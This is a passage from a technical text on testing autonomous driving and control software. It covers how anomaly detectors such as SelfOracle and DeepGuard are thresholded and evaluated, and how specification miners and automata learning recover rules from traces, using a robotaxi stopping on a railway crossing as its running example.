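| An engineer's stated expectations | Surprising if she thought about crossings | Anything sensible she did not foresee |

The taxi's own past behaviour is the easiest reference to obtain, and it is useful for detecting change. If a sensor begins to fail, we can compare its readings with earlier ones in the logs. But if a fault was there on the first day, its effects are included in what counts as normal.

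A physical model predicts how the taxi should move, given its engine, brakes and tyres. Some companies keep a "digital twin", a simulation that they continually update with data from one particular machine. These models are good for detecting physical problems. For example, the Cruise taxi finally stopped because its wheels were not turning as they should. But a physical model would not flag a taxi for stopping on a railway crossing, because the stop is physically normal.

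An earlier version of the software provides an expected behaviour for every input, as TCAS did in the tests of ACAS X. However, the earlier version may have the same long-standing faults as the taxi's current software.

*Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, by Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström at Waymo (2023), uses human drivers as the reference for normal behaviour. It measures when a road user's behaviour is surprising with models learnt from data, and suggests using such measures to evaluate both human and autonomous drivers. This reference is independent of the taxi's habits, but it depends on which people the company records and where.

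Stated expectations come closest to what people mean by surprise. *Prediction, Expectation, and Surprise* (2012) describes a traffic forecasting service that alerted users to conditions they would probably not expect. It compared the state of each known bottleneck with its usual state for that 15-minute period and day of the week, so a jam that occurred every Monday morning did not count as a surprise. The designers used these statistics to approximate what users believed, and suggested that a later version might let users adjust the model to their own knowledge.

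An engineer could do the same for the robotaxi by writing down that it should stop on the crossing in fewer than 1 in 1,000 queues. The reference would flag the taxi's habit at once. But this expectation is a written requirement with a probability attached, and a list of such expectations has the same gaps as any other specification.

### How data can carry an unwritten norm

A reference built from human driving, by contrast, can contain a norm that nobody wrote into the specification. Drivers avoid stopping on railway crossings because instructors told them not to, signs warn them, or they are afraid of trains. As a result, such stops appear in only 1 in 1,024 queues in the recordings. A program that counts the stops gives them a low probability, so it can flag the taxi's stop even if none of its programmers thought about railways.

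This works only if people follow the norm, the recordings include the relevant details (here, where the railway lines are), and people have faced the situation often enough for the counts to be reliable. For example, recordings of human drivers can't show how long it is normal to block a street while waiting for a remote operator's reply, as Waymo's cars did in the power cut, because human drivers never consult remote operators.

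People also break norms they hold. Suppose three in four drivers exceed the speed limit on a certain road. Measured against those drivers, a taxi that keeps to the limit is more surprising (2 bits) than one that speeds (about 0.4 bits).

The company could remove every driver with a speeding fine from the recordings. If three in four of the remaining drivers keep to the limit, the two scores swap and speeding becomes the surprising behaviour. Whoever chose the drivers has then put a speed limit into the reference model without writing it as a rule.

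## Anomaly detectors as judges of failure

A reference model gives each trace a score, but a score of 10 bits is neither a pass nor a fail. Somebody has to choose a cut-off and treat everything above it as suspect. An anomaly detector is a reference model with a cut-off, and it can act as an oracle without a written requirement. Engineers typically build one in five steps:

1. They record the system in nominal driving, meaning ordinary conditions in which it works.
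2. They fit a model to the recordings and use it to score each moment.
3. They fit a probability distribution to those scores.
4. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate $\varepsilon$, and set the threshold so that only a share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution lies above it.
5. They score new data and raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds the threshold.

If $F(x)$ is the probability that a nominal score is at most $x$, the threshold is

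$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$$

None of these steps involves a failure. The method is attractive because engineers need neither a list of rules nor recordings of crashes. But as a result, the threshold controls only how often the detector raises an alarm in nominal driving, not how many failures it misses.

### SelfOracle

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) built SelfOracle, an early detector of this kind. They tested three neural networks, Epoch, Chauffeur and NVIDIA's DAVE-2, which steer a car from camera images in a driving simulator from the online school Udacity.

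The researchers drove ten laps of each of three tracks themselves, which gave them 124,638 training images. They trained several autoencoders on images of normal driving. These networks compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from that code. They rebuild an image less accurately when it is unlike the images they were trained on, so the anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels.

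For one autoencoder, the errors in normal driving fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, with shape 15 and rate 392. The average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. The threshold is about 0.056 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and about 0.065 for a rate of 1%. SelfOracle averages the error over several frames before comparing it with the threshold, so that one odd frame doesn't set off an alarm.

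For the test, the researchers added darkness, rain, snow and fog, which grew and faded over 60 seconds. They ran 72 simulations, one for each combination of three networks, three tracks and eight sets of conditions (one of them normal). They counted hitting something and leaving the road as misbehaviour. A SelfOracle alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came within a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the misbehaviour.

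The best autoencoder overall gave these results:

| | Target false-alarm rate 5% | Target false-alarm rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviours predicted | 405 of 526 (77%) | 294 of 526 (56%) |
| False alarms in normal conditions | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| False alarms in added darkness and weather | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 28% | 32% |

(The paper's introduction quotes a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions alongside the 77%, but the results table gives 4.6%.)

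The researchers set the threshold using normal driving, so false alarms stayed below the target in normal conditions but exceeded it in bad weather and darkness. At the 5% setting, 1,027 of the 1,432 alarms in bad weather and darkness were false. DeepRoad, an earlier method for checking camera images, did worse, predicting 33% of misbehaviours with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%.

The choice of threshold can matter as much as the model. One variant of SelfOracle, which predicted each frame from the frames before it, did slightly better than the best autoencoder on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. But with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it predicted only 10% of misbehaviours and raised no false alarms in normal conditions. The lack of false alarms suggests that the distribution fitted to its errors described them badly and put the threshold too high.

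The researchers also tested earlier warnings and found that predictions were still fairly good about six seconds before a misbehaviour. They caution that this may partly reflect the test's design, because the weather worsened gradually, so the images already looked unusual well before the car crashed.

### DeepGuard

*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) used the same simulator and the same three driving networks. Its best autoencoder predicted 93% of failures with Chauffeur, 83% with DAVE-2 and 80% with Epoch. False-alarm rates were between 10% and 15%, and between 26% and 40% of alarms were correct. These detection rates are higher than SelfOracle's, but the paper's SelfOracle figures are identical to those in the earlier publication. The two tools were therefore probably not tested on the same runs, and part of the gain may come from differences in the data.

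DeepGuard also acts on its alarms. It can warn the driver when the reconstruction error passes 0.05. From 0.059 it slows the car, and from 0.069 it applies the emergency brake and hands over control. Hussain and colleagues report that these measures prevented 87% to 89% of the failures the detector predicted.

This kind of automatic response can itself break an unwritten constraint. If low sun on wet rails pushed the error above 0.069 while the robotaxi was on the railway crossing, the emergency brake would stop it there.

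### Unusual input and wrong behaviour

SelfOracle's input is the camera image, not what the car does in response. Its results for the three driving networks illustrate the difference. At the 5% setting, the best autoencoder raised 453 alarms with DAVE-2, 489 with Epoch and 490 with Chauffeur. But Chauffeur had only 121 misbehaviours to predict, compared with 196 for DAVE-2 and 209 for Epoch. The safest driver set off as many alarms as the others, as we'd expect if the alarms depended mainly on the weather. (These counts leave out repeated false alarms in quick succession, so they are only a rough guide.)

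Unusual images still helped predict crashes in this experiment because bad weather and darkness caused many of the crashes. If the robotaxi stops on the rails behind a van on a sunny afternoon, however, its camera shows the back of a van, as it does in any queue, so the reconstruction error would probably be low. But the harmless horse-drawn carriage could set off an alarm.

A detector can take behaviour as input instead. *EvoEye*, a study of Apollo by Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), varied the traffic rather than the weather. The researchers compared their own monitor with an autoencoder inspired by SelfOracle, but gave the autoencoder messages from inside Apollo, including the car's planned path and control commands. They trained it on moments without a collision. Their own monitor used similar messages but learnt from examples labelled by whether a collision followed within three seconds.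 They chose both thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate and got the following results.

| | Highway: pre-collision moments detected | Highway: correct alarms | Junction: pre-collision moments detected | Junction: correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 11.1% | 5.7% | 23.4% | 32.6% |
| Monitor trained on collisions | 48.9% | 21.7% | 64.8% | 71.1% |

On the highway, 3.8% of all moments came shortly before a collision, so the autoencoder's alarms were only slightly better than picking moments at random. Giving a detector the car's plans and commands is therefore not enough, because most unusual manoeuvres are safe and some dangerous ones look ordinary. The monitor trained on collisions did much better, with median warning times of 4.2 seconds on the highway and 2.8 seconds at the junction, but the researchers had told it what counted as a failure.

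*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested more directly whether unfamiliar scenes predict bad plans. The researchers studied VAD, a neural network that plans a car's path from camera images, on recordings of real driving. They counted a plan as a failure if it strayed more than 2 metres on average from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it would have caused a collision that the human avoided. They scored each monitor by the probability that it ranks a random failure above a random success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

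| What the monitor used | Trained on labelled failures? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the front-camera features | No | 0.500 |
| Novelty of VAD's overhead view of the scene | No | 0.526 |
| VAD's internal planning data | Yes | 0.844 |
| The car's motion, driving command and planned path | Yes | 0.900 |

Novelty was almost useless here. The last two monitors had different inputs and learnt from labelled failures, so the comparison can't show which advantage mattered more. In a separate test on LaneSegNet, a network that draws maps of lanes, novelty reached 0.729. An unfamiliar scene seems to predict a network's errors in reading the road better than it predicts a planner's bad choices.

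A monitor with a high score may be detecting risky situations rather than mistakes. When Advani and colleagues looked for plans that pointed more than 10 degrees away from the human's direction, a monitor that received only the driving command, such as "turn left", scored 0.795. Such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths alone, every monitor scored close to chance.

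Some detectors separate these kinds of anomaly. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) uses one model for strange scenes, another for strange movements of two road users relative to each other, and a third for objects that depart from their predicted paths, so an engineer can see which kind of anomaly triggered the alarm. But all three models could miss the taxi's habitual stop on the crossing.

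### Validation against known failures

Stocco and colleagues define a misbehaviour as a case where the system violates its requirements. DeepGuard's two requirements are that the car follows the centre of the lane and does not collide. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor tested on collisions, red lights, stop signs and departures from the route. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) compares detectors for robots and defines failure as not completing the benchmark task. The measured false-alarm rates in that paper stayed close to the intended rate, with a median of 9.7%, so calibration can work well.

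In all these tests, somebody had already written down what counted as failure, so a high detection rate shows that the alarms match known failures. An alarm four seconds before a crash is valuable because it leaves time to brake, unlike a formula that detects the crash itself. But a high detection rate is weak evidence that the same detector would flag violations of rules nobody wrote down.

This way of scoring can count a discovery as a mistake. If a detector flagged the robotaxi's stop on the rails and no collision followed, the evaluation would record a false alarm. Engineers who adjusted the detector to reduce false alarms would make it less likely to flag the next such stop. Some of SelfOracle's 1,027 false alarms may have come just before driving that a passenger would dislike. The researchers mention jerky steering and weaving around the centre line as possible misbehaviours but did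 not test for them.

A conventional score can also miss serious faults. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tested whether simulated driving agents continue when the way is clear enough and stop when it is blocked. An agent called BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest standard driving score, 71.8, but the lowest decision accuracy of any driving agent, 0.26. An agent that always stopped would have scored 0.5. Engineers who validated a detector against the standard score alone could miss this weakness.

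### Withholding a requirement

An experiment could measure whether a detector finds violations of a rule its designers didn't have. The robotaxi company might run it like this:

1. One group writes ten requirements and hides one of them, such as the rule about the railway crossing.
2. A second group, which knows only the other nine, builds a detector and fixes its threshold.
3. The first group uses the hidden rule to find new traces that violate it but satisfy the other nine.
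4. It counts how many of these the detector flags, and how many traces it flags among those that satisfy all ten rules.
5. The company repeats the experiment with a different rule hidden each time.

The second group must not know the hidden rule when it chooses the detector's inputs, because an engineer thinking of the crossing could include the map's railway lines among them. Step 3 excludes traces that also break a known rule, so that the detector gets no credit for flagging a near-collision that happens to occur on the rails.

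Suppose the detector flags 3 of 60 stops on the crossing and 1% of acceptable traces. It is then five times as likely to flag a violation as an acceptable trace, so its flags carry some information about the rule, but it misses 57 of the 60 stops.

The published evaluations of SelfOracle, DeepGuard and EvoEye do not include such a test. Advani and colleagues came close by calculating novelty scores without using the definition of failure, though they knew the definition and it was a standard one. Their scores for planning were little better than guesswork. Du and Driggs-Campbell made a similar comparison for a search method, judging its results by safe-distance rules that were not part of the reward.

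Advani and colleagues also released labels for several kinds of failure, which would make a fuller test fairly easy to run. A team could train a monitor only on plans that stray from the human's path, then test it on plans that stay close to that path but touch the edge of the road.

Somebody managed to write down each hidden rule, so even a good result might not carry over to rules that nobody has managed to write, which may be harder to detect.

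Another option is to use people's reactions as labels. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 150 drivers of cars with driving assistance and identified 1,793 moments when a driver took back control. Some drivers may have disliked what the car was doing without having a rule in mind, but others may have wanted to take an exit. When the researchers withheld all signs of the driver's own steering and braking, their models predicted these moments little better than chance.

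### Rare failures and false alarms

A detector also has to cope with the rarity of what it is looking for. Suppose the robotaxi company has 100,000 traces, of which 50 violate an unwritten constraint. Its detector flags 80% of the violations and 1% of the acceptable traces. That gives

$$0.8 \times 50 = 40 \quad \text{real alarms}$$

$$0.01 \times 99{,}950 \approx 1{,}000 \quad \text{false alarms}$$

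so only 40 of about 1,040 alarms, or 4%, are real. The detector has still helped a great deal. Without it, a reviewer would find one violation in every 2,000 traces on average, and with it she finds one in every 26 alarms. But somebody has to look at all 1,040, and ten violations are not among them.

In general, if a share $p$ of traces are violations, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

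$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

For half the alarms to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.04%.

Published detectors are often tested where failures are much more common than in the robotaxi's traces. In SelfOracle's test with added weather and darkness, 28% of its alarms were correct, partly because about one window in 17 came before a misbehaviour. With the same detection and false-alarm rates on the robotaxi's traces, it would raise nearly 12,000 alarms, and about one in 310 would be correct.

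Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring a warning to persist. *LSRE* (2025) describes a driving monitor that wrongly flagged 8.29% of frames as unsafe during 30 minutes of normal simulated driving. Smoothing its output over time reduced this to 0.98%, which is still about 18 seconds of false warnings.

Search can raise the share of alarms that are real by making violations more common. If a search that favours dense traffic raises the number of violations from 50 to 1,000 in 100,000 traces, the company's detector would produce 800 real alarms and 990 false ones, so 45% would be real. But search also produces unusual situations, which tend to set off false alarms. SelfOracle's false-alarm rate was about 2.6 times as high when weather effects and darkness were added as in normal conditions. If the company's false-alarm rate rose by the same factor, about 24% of alarms would be real,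 which is still six times the original share.

All these figures assume that the detector flags 80% of violations. Tests on crashes can't establish that rate for an unwritten constraint. If the detector's only input is the camera image, it might flag stops on the rails no more often than stops in any other queue. It would then flag 1% of them, and the company could read all 1,000 or so alarms from its original traces without finding a stop on the crossing.

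## Mining specifications from observed behaviour

When an anomaly detector raises an alarm, the reviewer still has to work out which rule the trace broke, if any. A specification miner instead takes a system's traces or code and returns rules that the system appears to obey, in a form that people can read and a computer can check.

Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013), in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, built a tool that mines requirements for the control software in cars, because requirements in that industry are rarely formal. Typical examples are "better fuel-efficiency" and "signal should eventually settle", and old software may have no written requirements at all.

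### A template and a loop

The user gives the miner a template, which is an STL formula with some of its numbers left blank. For a car's automatic transmission, one template was

$$G(\text{speed} < a) \text{ and } G(\text{engine speed} < b)$$

and the miner had to find $a$ and $b$. It works in a loop:

1. It simulates the system on at least one ordinary input.
2. It fills the blanks with the tightest numbers that all the traces so far satisfy.
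3. A falsification tool searches for an input that breaks the resulting formula.
4. If the tool finds one, the miner adds the new trace to its collection and returns to step 2. If not, it returns the formula.

In specification mining, falsification tests a candidate formula that the miner inferred from observed behaviour. A counterexample is used to correct that formula and doesn't necessarily mean that the system is faulty.

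Suppose the robotaxi company uses the template "the taxi never stands still for longer than $d$ seconds". In the first few runs the longest stop lasts 12 seconds, so the miner tries $d = 12$. The falsification tool then finds a red light that holds the taxi for 28 seconds, so the miner tries $d = 28$. If the tool can't find a longer stop, the mined rule is "the taxi never stands still for longer than 28 seconds".

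The limits in a mined rule have to be tight, because a loose rule such as "the car never exceeds the speed of light" fits every trace and is useless. The user sets a tolerance, such as 1 mph, and the miner must choose each limit so that tightening it by that much would make some trace break the rule.

#### Why binary search works

Many templates are monotonic, which means that moving a number in one direction can only make the formula easier to satisfy. For example, a trace that stays below 160 mph also stays below 170 mph. The miner can therefore fill in the blank without trying every value, which would be slow.

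Suppose the car's top speed in the traces is 155.5 mph and the miner searches for a limit between 0 and 200 mph. It tries 100, which fails, so every lower limit fails too. It tries 150, which also fails, and then 175, which passes, so every higher limit passes too. Each check halves the remaining range, and after eight checks the range is less than 1 mph wide. Trying every whole number could take 200 checks.

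The saving grows with the number of blanks. A grid with 200 values for each of three blanks has eight million combinations, while three successive binary searches need about 24 checks. Binary search fails without monotonicity. If the template requires the car to change gear between seconds $s$ and $s+5$, the formula might hold for $s = 3$, fail for $s = 10$ and hold again for $s = 17$, so the result for one value can't be used to infer the results for values on either side.

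Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide for every template whether it is monotonic. But they used Z3, a program that checks logical formulas automatically, to confirm that all their templates for the transmission were monotonic.

With two or more blanks, there may be no single tightest answer, and the user's priorities determine which rule the miner returns. In another template, the car cannot reach 100 mph within $d$ seconds while the engine stays below $b$ rpm. The miner found two rules that fit the traces, returning 12.2 seconds and 4,997 rpm when the researchers prioritised time, and 49.9 seconds and 3,278 rpm when they prioritised engine speed.

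#### What the transmission does

The researchers started with the requirement that the car never exceed 120 mph or 4,500 rpm. Simulation showed that it could, but a failed requirement doesn't reveal the true limits. Mining gave limits of 155 mph and 4,858 rpm.

Jin and colleagues also mined the shortest time the car spends in second gear, because rapid gear changes make the ride jerky. The miner found that the transmission could leave second gear after as little as 0.112 seconds (0.102 in the results table). This was not clearly a fault, because in the trace the car was accelerating through first, second and third gear. They considered it definitely undesirable for the car to enter second gear briefly and then return to the gear it came from, but a variant of the template found no such case.

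In *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, a longer version of the study, Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015) show how much such a rule depends on search effort. They repeated the second-gear experiment with different numbers of random starting points for the falsification tool.

| Starting points | Simulations | Mined rule: the car stays in second gear for at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 1.05 seconds |
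| 100 | 243 | 0.137 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1,246 | 0.059 seconds |

The first rule is wrong by a factor of nearly 18. This template is difficult to search because gears are whole numbers, so the robustness stays flat over large regions and gives the optimiser no direction. A miner stops when its falsification tool finds no counterexample, so its rules can be wrong if the search missed one.

*Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos, 2015) addresses the same problem by finding the range of numbers for which the template fails. That range is certain because a counterexample supports it. A trace in which the car leaves second gear after 0.059 seconds proves that "at least 0.1 seconds" is false, but the experiment doesn't prove that "at least 0.05 seconds" is true.

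### A bug in a diesel engine

Jin and colleagues then applied their miner to an industrial model, an experimental controller for a diesel engine's air supply. The model had more than 4,000 Simulink blocks. Its inputs were the fuel injection rate and engine speed, and its output was the pressure in the intake manifold, which distributes air to the cylinders.

The designers told the researchers that overshoot mattered, meaning how high the pressure rises after a sudden change in fuel injection, so the researchers mined a limit on the highest pressure. The falsification tool found violations of seven candidate limits but found no violation of the eighth. This took 7,000 simulations and 13 hours.

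Next they mined how quickly the pressure settles. If $x$ is the difference between the actual pressure and the intended one, the template was

$$G_{[d,\infty)}(|x| < a)$$

which means that from second $d$ until the end of the run, the error stays below $a$. A designer told them that settling quickly was more important than settling precisely, as long as the error stayed within 10% of the signal's amplitude. So the miner made $d$ as small as it could before it turned to $a$.

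The procedure stopped after four rounds, with $d$ almost at the end of the run and the error still above the designer's tolerance. Jin and colleagues withheld the real figures for commercial reasons, but in a 50-second run the successive values of $d$ might have been 4, 7, 11 and 49.8 seconds. The falsification tool had found an input that made the pressure oscillate without settling, which engineers call hunting.

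Jin and colleagues had not expected the oscillation, and the designers confirmed that it was a real bug. It came from one incorrect value in a lookup table, which stores results so that the controller doesn't have to calculate them each time. The designers corrected the value and also simplified the model to about 3,000 blocks. When the researchers mined the settling time again, over 18 rounds and about nine hours, the worst trace they found no longer showed the oscillation.

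This is the strongest published example here of mining that exposed a fault no formal requirement covered. People and software shared the work.

| Part of the work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the signal and the template | The researchers, after talking to the designers |
| Reaching the bad trace | The falsification tool, as it tried to break each candidate rule |
| Flagging it | The mined settling time, which ran to the end of the trace with too large an error |
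| Recognising it as wrong | The researchers, who found it unexpected, and the designers, who confirmed the bug |
| Stating the constraint | People, mostly beforehand, through the template and the 10% tolerance |

The designers evidently had the constraint in mind before anyone ran the miner. They wanted the pressure to settle, and one of them could say how precisely it should do so. The experiment therefore discovered a violation of a rule that the designer had already mostly supplied in conversation.

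An ordinary falsification search would probably have found the bug if someone who knew the designer's tolerance had written a simple requirement, that the error must be within 10% during the last few seconds of the run. Jin and colleagues argue instead that the search would have needed a formula for the oscillation itself, which is tedious to write when nobody knows the oscillation's size, frequency or start time. But nobody had written the simpler requirement either, and the miner didn't need anyone to choose a deadline. An engineer unsure whether to require settling within 5 or 10 seconds can still see that a settling time equal to the whole run is absurd.

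The template also made the search explore behaviour that a fixed requirement might have left unexplored. Each candidate rule fitted every trace found so far, so the next counterexample had to settle more slowly than all of those traces. A falsification search against a loose, fixed deadline would not have these successive intermediate targets.

It is reasonable to ask of almost any controller whether it settles. Jin and colleagues (2015) collected a small library of templates for such questions, mostly from designers, covering overshoot, settling time, average error and the time spent in each mode. Like the general norms that let fuzzers test programs without knowing what the programs are for, the library applies to many machines. However, it covers only the qualities that control engineers already measure, so it has no template for rules such as where a car may stop.

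Mining also produced traces that the researchers could not classify with confidence. Some showed what looked like Zeno behaviour, in which a model switches modes faster and faster without limit. The researchers suspected either an error in the model or badly chosen settings in the program that solves its equations. In the second case, the trace would be an artefact of the simulation.

### Miners that need less guidance

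For ordinary programs, Michael Ernst and his colleagues built Daikon, which doesn't need a template written for each program. It records the values of variables at points such as the start and end of each function. It starts with a large built-in set of candidate rules, for instance that a variable never changes, that one number is always smaller than another, or that a list is in order. It discards each rule that a run violates and reports the remaining rules that are unlikely to hold by coincidence.

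If a tester runs Daikon on a function that sorts lists, it may report that the output is in order and has the same length as the input. If every test list had fewer than 100 items, it may also report that lists have fewer than 100 items, which describes the tests rather than the function. Daikon takes its candidate properties from a set of templates that a person wrote once for all programs.

Other miners learn the structure of a temporal formula as well as its numbers. Jin and colleagues (2015) describe a method by Kong and others that considers only formulas linking a cause to an effect. This restriction lets the program order the formulas systematically and search for the structure and the numbers together. A miner can also learn from examples labelled good or bad. Mohammadinejad and colleagues' miner of input assumptions uses a written requirement to determine the labels. If people chose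 the labels instead, the formula would reflect their judgement, whereas unlabelled traces show only what happened.

#### Learning a state machine

Automata learning produces a state machine instead of a formula. A state machine is a diagram of the states a system can be in and the inputs that move it from one to another. Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning*, present a method called MELA for systems whose inputs are numbers.

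One of the test systems was a commercial intrusion detector, which watches the traffic through a network router for attacks that flood their target. It reports one of five states: safe, warning, tending warning, tending alert or alert. Under its two written requirements, it must move from safe through warning to alert when an attack happens, and return the same way when the attack stops. Neither requirement mentions the two "tending" states, so part of the detector's behaviour was unspecified.

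MELA proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the system on varied inputs and samples the results at regular intervals.
2. It selects the inputs that best predict the system's state.
3. It uses decision trees to divide each input into ranges. For the number of network flows, it chose low (below 454), medium (454 to 3,499) and high (3,500 or more).
4. It arranges all the traces in a tree, with one path for each trace, and then merges compatible states until it has a compact diagram.
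5. It tests the diagram on new traces from the same system and collects more data if the match is poor.

Engineers can then check properties of the diagram automatically. On average, diagrams built from MELA's ranges were about half the size of those built from equal-width input ranges and 42% more accurate. Seven of its nine diagrams of the intrusion detector matched every new trace. But accuracy here means agreement with the system's behaviour, so a diagram that correctly showed a detector ignoring every attack would score 100%.

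The diagrams revealed behaviour that the requirements left out. Attacks with few flows did not move the detector out of the safe state, although the requirement made no exception for small attacks. A domain expert explained that such attacks don't degrade the service, so nobody expects the detector to react. The mismatch therefore came from an unwritten permission, as in the case of the cyclist who rides up to the stationary taxi.

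In another case, the detector left the alert state while a medium-volume attack was still under way. In the paper's simplified diagram, it drops to the warning state. An administrator might consider that sensible because the attack has weakened, or alarming because it hasn't stopped, and the diagram doesn't show which view is right.

The diagrams can also reflect the test set-up. They never showed normal traffic with a high number of flows. This matched the expert's intuition that only attackers produce so many flows, but the researchers' own equipment generated all the traffic. If real users produced a surge, for instance during a popular broadcast, the diagrams would not show how the detector reacts. Ayoughi and colleagues warn that when a property holds only because its condition never arises, either the simulation is too narrow or the system really does avoid that situation.

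### What a system does and what it should do

The main objection to mining is that it recovers what a system does, whereas a specification should state what the system ought to do. A miner such as Jin and colleagues' returns only rules that every trace in its collection satisfies. If the collection includes the taxi's stop on the railway crossing, every rule the miner returns permits that stop.

A consistent fault can therefore become a requirement. Suppose the robotaxi always stops about 3 metres behind the vehicle ahead, even when that means stopping on the rails. The miner might return "in a queue, the taxi stops between 2.5 and 3.5 metres behind the next vehicle", which accurately describes what the taxi does. If the company adopts this as a requirement and later repairs the taxi so that it waits before the crossing, the repaired taxi will fail the requirement because it leaves a gap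 of 20 metres.

Upper limits go wrong in a different way, by being too loose. If the diesel engineers had accepted the first mined settling time, their requirement would have allowed the pressure nearly the whole run to settle. Both the repaired controller and the faulty one would have passed.

In a set of slides, *Mining Requirements from Closed Loop Control Models*, Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues raise the objection that engineers are supposed to check the design against the requirements. They answer that development doesn't always proceed in that order, and that engineers often still have to identify the requirements for a controller's performance. *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems* describes mined formulas as "de facto logical specifications", which an engineer then refines into formal requirements. On this view, a mined formula is a description of behaviour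 until an engineer revises it.

Hoxha and colleagues note that when a requirement fails, engineers often can't change the design and should update the guarantee instead, which is easy to skip. Updating the guarantee is honest if the customer knows it is now weaker and accepts it. But it could also legitimise a fault if nobody asks whether the weaker guarantee is good enough.

Ayoughi and colleagues turned an observed behaviour directly into a requirement. They observed that attacks of medium volume did not move the detector from the tending states to alert, and proposed a refined requirement under which such attacks "shall not" do so. The expert had said that the observed behaviour matched intuition, which is some support. But an expert can find it unsurprising that the detector stays below alert without wanting to forbid it from raising one in these cases. The paper doesn't report that anyone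 asked whether alerts should be forbidden.

#### Is an absurd rule easier to spot?

One reply to the objection is that mined rules can expose a fault even though they permit it. A person who would never read thousands of traces can read a short list of rules, and a bad rule may look absurd. The diesel case supports this, since a single number at the end of its range was enough to draw attention to the oscillation.

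The robotaxi company could try the same by mining the longest stop at each of 60 points along the route. The engineer could read those 60 numbers in a few minutes, whereas watching all 1,500 runs would take 25 hours. If the list includes "railway crossing: 25 seconds", the engineer will object at once.

However, she can do so only if the list names the crossing. An entry that reads "point 37: 25 seconds" looks much like "point 12: 28 seconds", which is a traffic light. If the company mines only the longest stop on the route, the result is the stop at the traffic light, and the crossing is left out. The template's designer has to divide behaviour finely enough to separate the bad case from the harmless ones, as the designer of a behaviour descriptor does in novelty search.

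Finer templates also produce more rules. With 20 signals, a highest and a lowest value for each, and 60 points, the company would have 2,400 rules, more than it has traces. Each rule takes less time to read than a replay, but most would be dull, and the reader would become less attentive.

Daikon deletes a candidate rule as soon as one run breaks it, so some faults appear as a missing rule. If the taxi stops on the crossing even once, Daikon drops "the taxi keeps moving on the crossing" from its list, and the engineer would have to notice that a rule she might have expected is missing. A template with a blank for a number handles this better, because a violation changes the number but keeps the rule visible.

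A mined rule can also look absurd without indicating a fault. The 0.112 seconds in second gear seemed alarming until the researchers looked at the order of the gears. Readers therefore also need the trace behind each strange rule. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Ayoughi and colleagues compared people who read mined rules with people who read traces, so we don't know how much more the rules help.

#### Are exceptions suspicious?

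Another approach uses rules that nearly always hold. If a system obeys a rule 999 times in 1,000, the one exception may well be a mistake. In 2001, Dawson Engler and his colleagues at Stanford used this idea to find bugs in operating systems. Their tools inferred rules from the code, such as releasing a lock after taking it, and reported where the code broke them.

This avoids the logical problem because the miner no longer requires every trace to satisfy the rule. But whether it helps depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose the company's miner reports any habit that holds in at least 95% of the queues at the crossing.

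| How often the taxi stops on the rails | Mined rule | Flagged exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 queue in 1,000 | It waits before the crossing | The stop on the rails |
| 1 queue in 8 | None | None |
| 999 queues in 1,000 | It stops on the crossing | The one time it waited |

The method works in the first row. In the second, the taxi waits before the crossing in only 87.5% of queues, so the miner reports no rule and flags nothing. Lowering the threshold to 80% would recover the rule, but it would also turn many meaningless habits into rules, such as usually turning left at the bakery. In the third row, the miner flags the only correct run. The same problem arose when surprise was measured against the taxi's own past, and a rule mined from recordings of human drivers would be less prone to it.

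Some miners also remove exceptions before anyone can see them. MELA needs consistent traces, so when two traces have the same simplified inputs but lead to different states, it first tries finer ranges and then deletes traces until the conflict disappears. In the experiments it deleted only 0.1% of traces, which hardly affects the diagram's accuracy, but Ayoughi and colleagues acknowledge that the deleted traces may contain rare behaviour. A company looking for suspicious exceptions should read those traces first.

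Jin and colleagues' loop also produces exceptions, since each counterexample breaks a rule that every earlier trace obeyed. The company could therefore keep the trace that set the final number for each of its 60 points. If each point needed 500 one-minute simulations, the mining would take about three weeks on one computer. The search would push the taxi towards longer stops at every point, including the crossing, and the engineers would have 60 replays to watch instead of 30,000.

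## People reading strange traces

Someone still has to watch those 60 replays, or review the 1,040 alarms from the robotaxi company's anomaly detector. Like a detector, a person reading traces misses some bad ones and flags some acceptable ones.

### From a pile of alarms to a rule

Testers call the sorting of flagged traces triage. The reader puts each trace into one of three groups: failures, harmless oddities, and artefacts of the test, such as a simulated cyclist who rides through a wall. Watching 1,040 one-minute replays takes more than 17 hours, so a company would normally shrink the pile first:

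1. A program deletes near-copies, such as runs that differ only in a cyclist who starts a tenth of a second later.
2. It groups the remaining traces into clusters with similar features.
3. It picks one or more representatives from each cluster.
4. The reader replays them.
5. She decides which of the three groups each one belongs to.
6. For each failure she writes a rule, and a program checks every stored trace against it.

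The last step can recover much of what the earlier steps left out. If the reader recognises one stop on the rails and writes a good rule, the program can find the other 39 stops that the detector flagged and the ten it missed.

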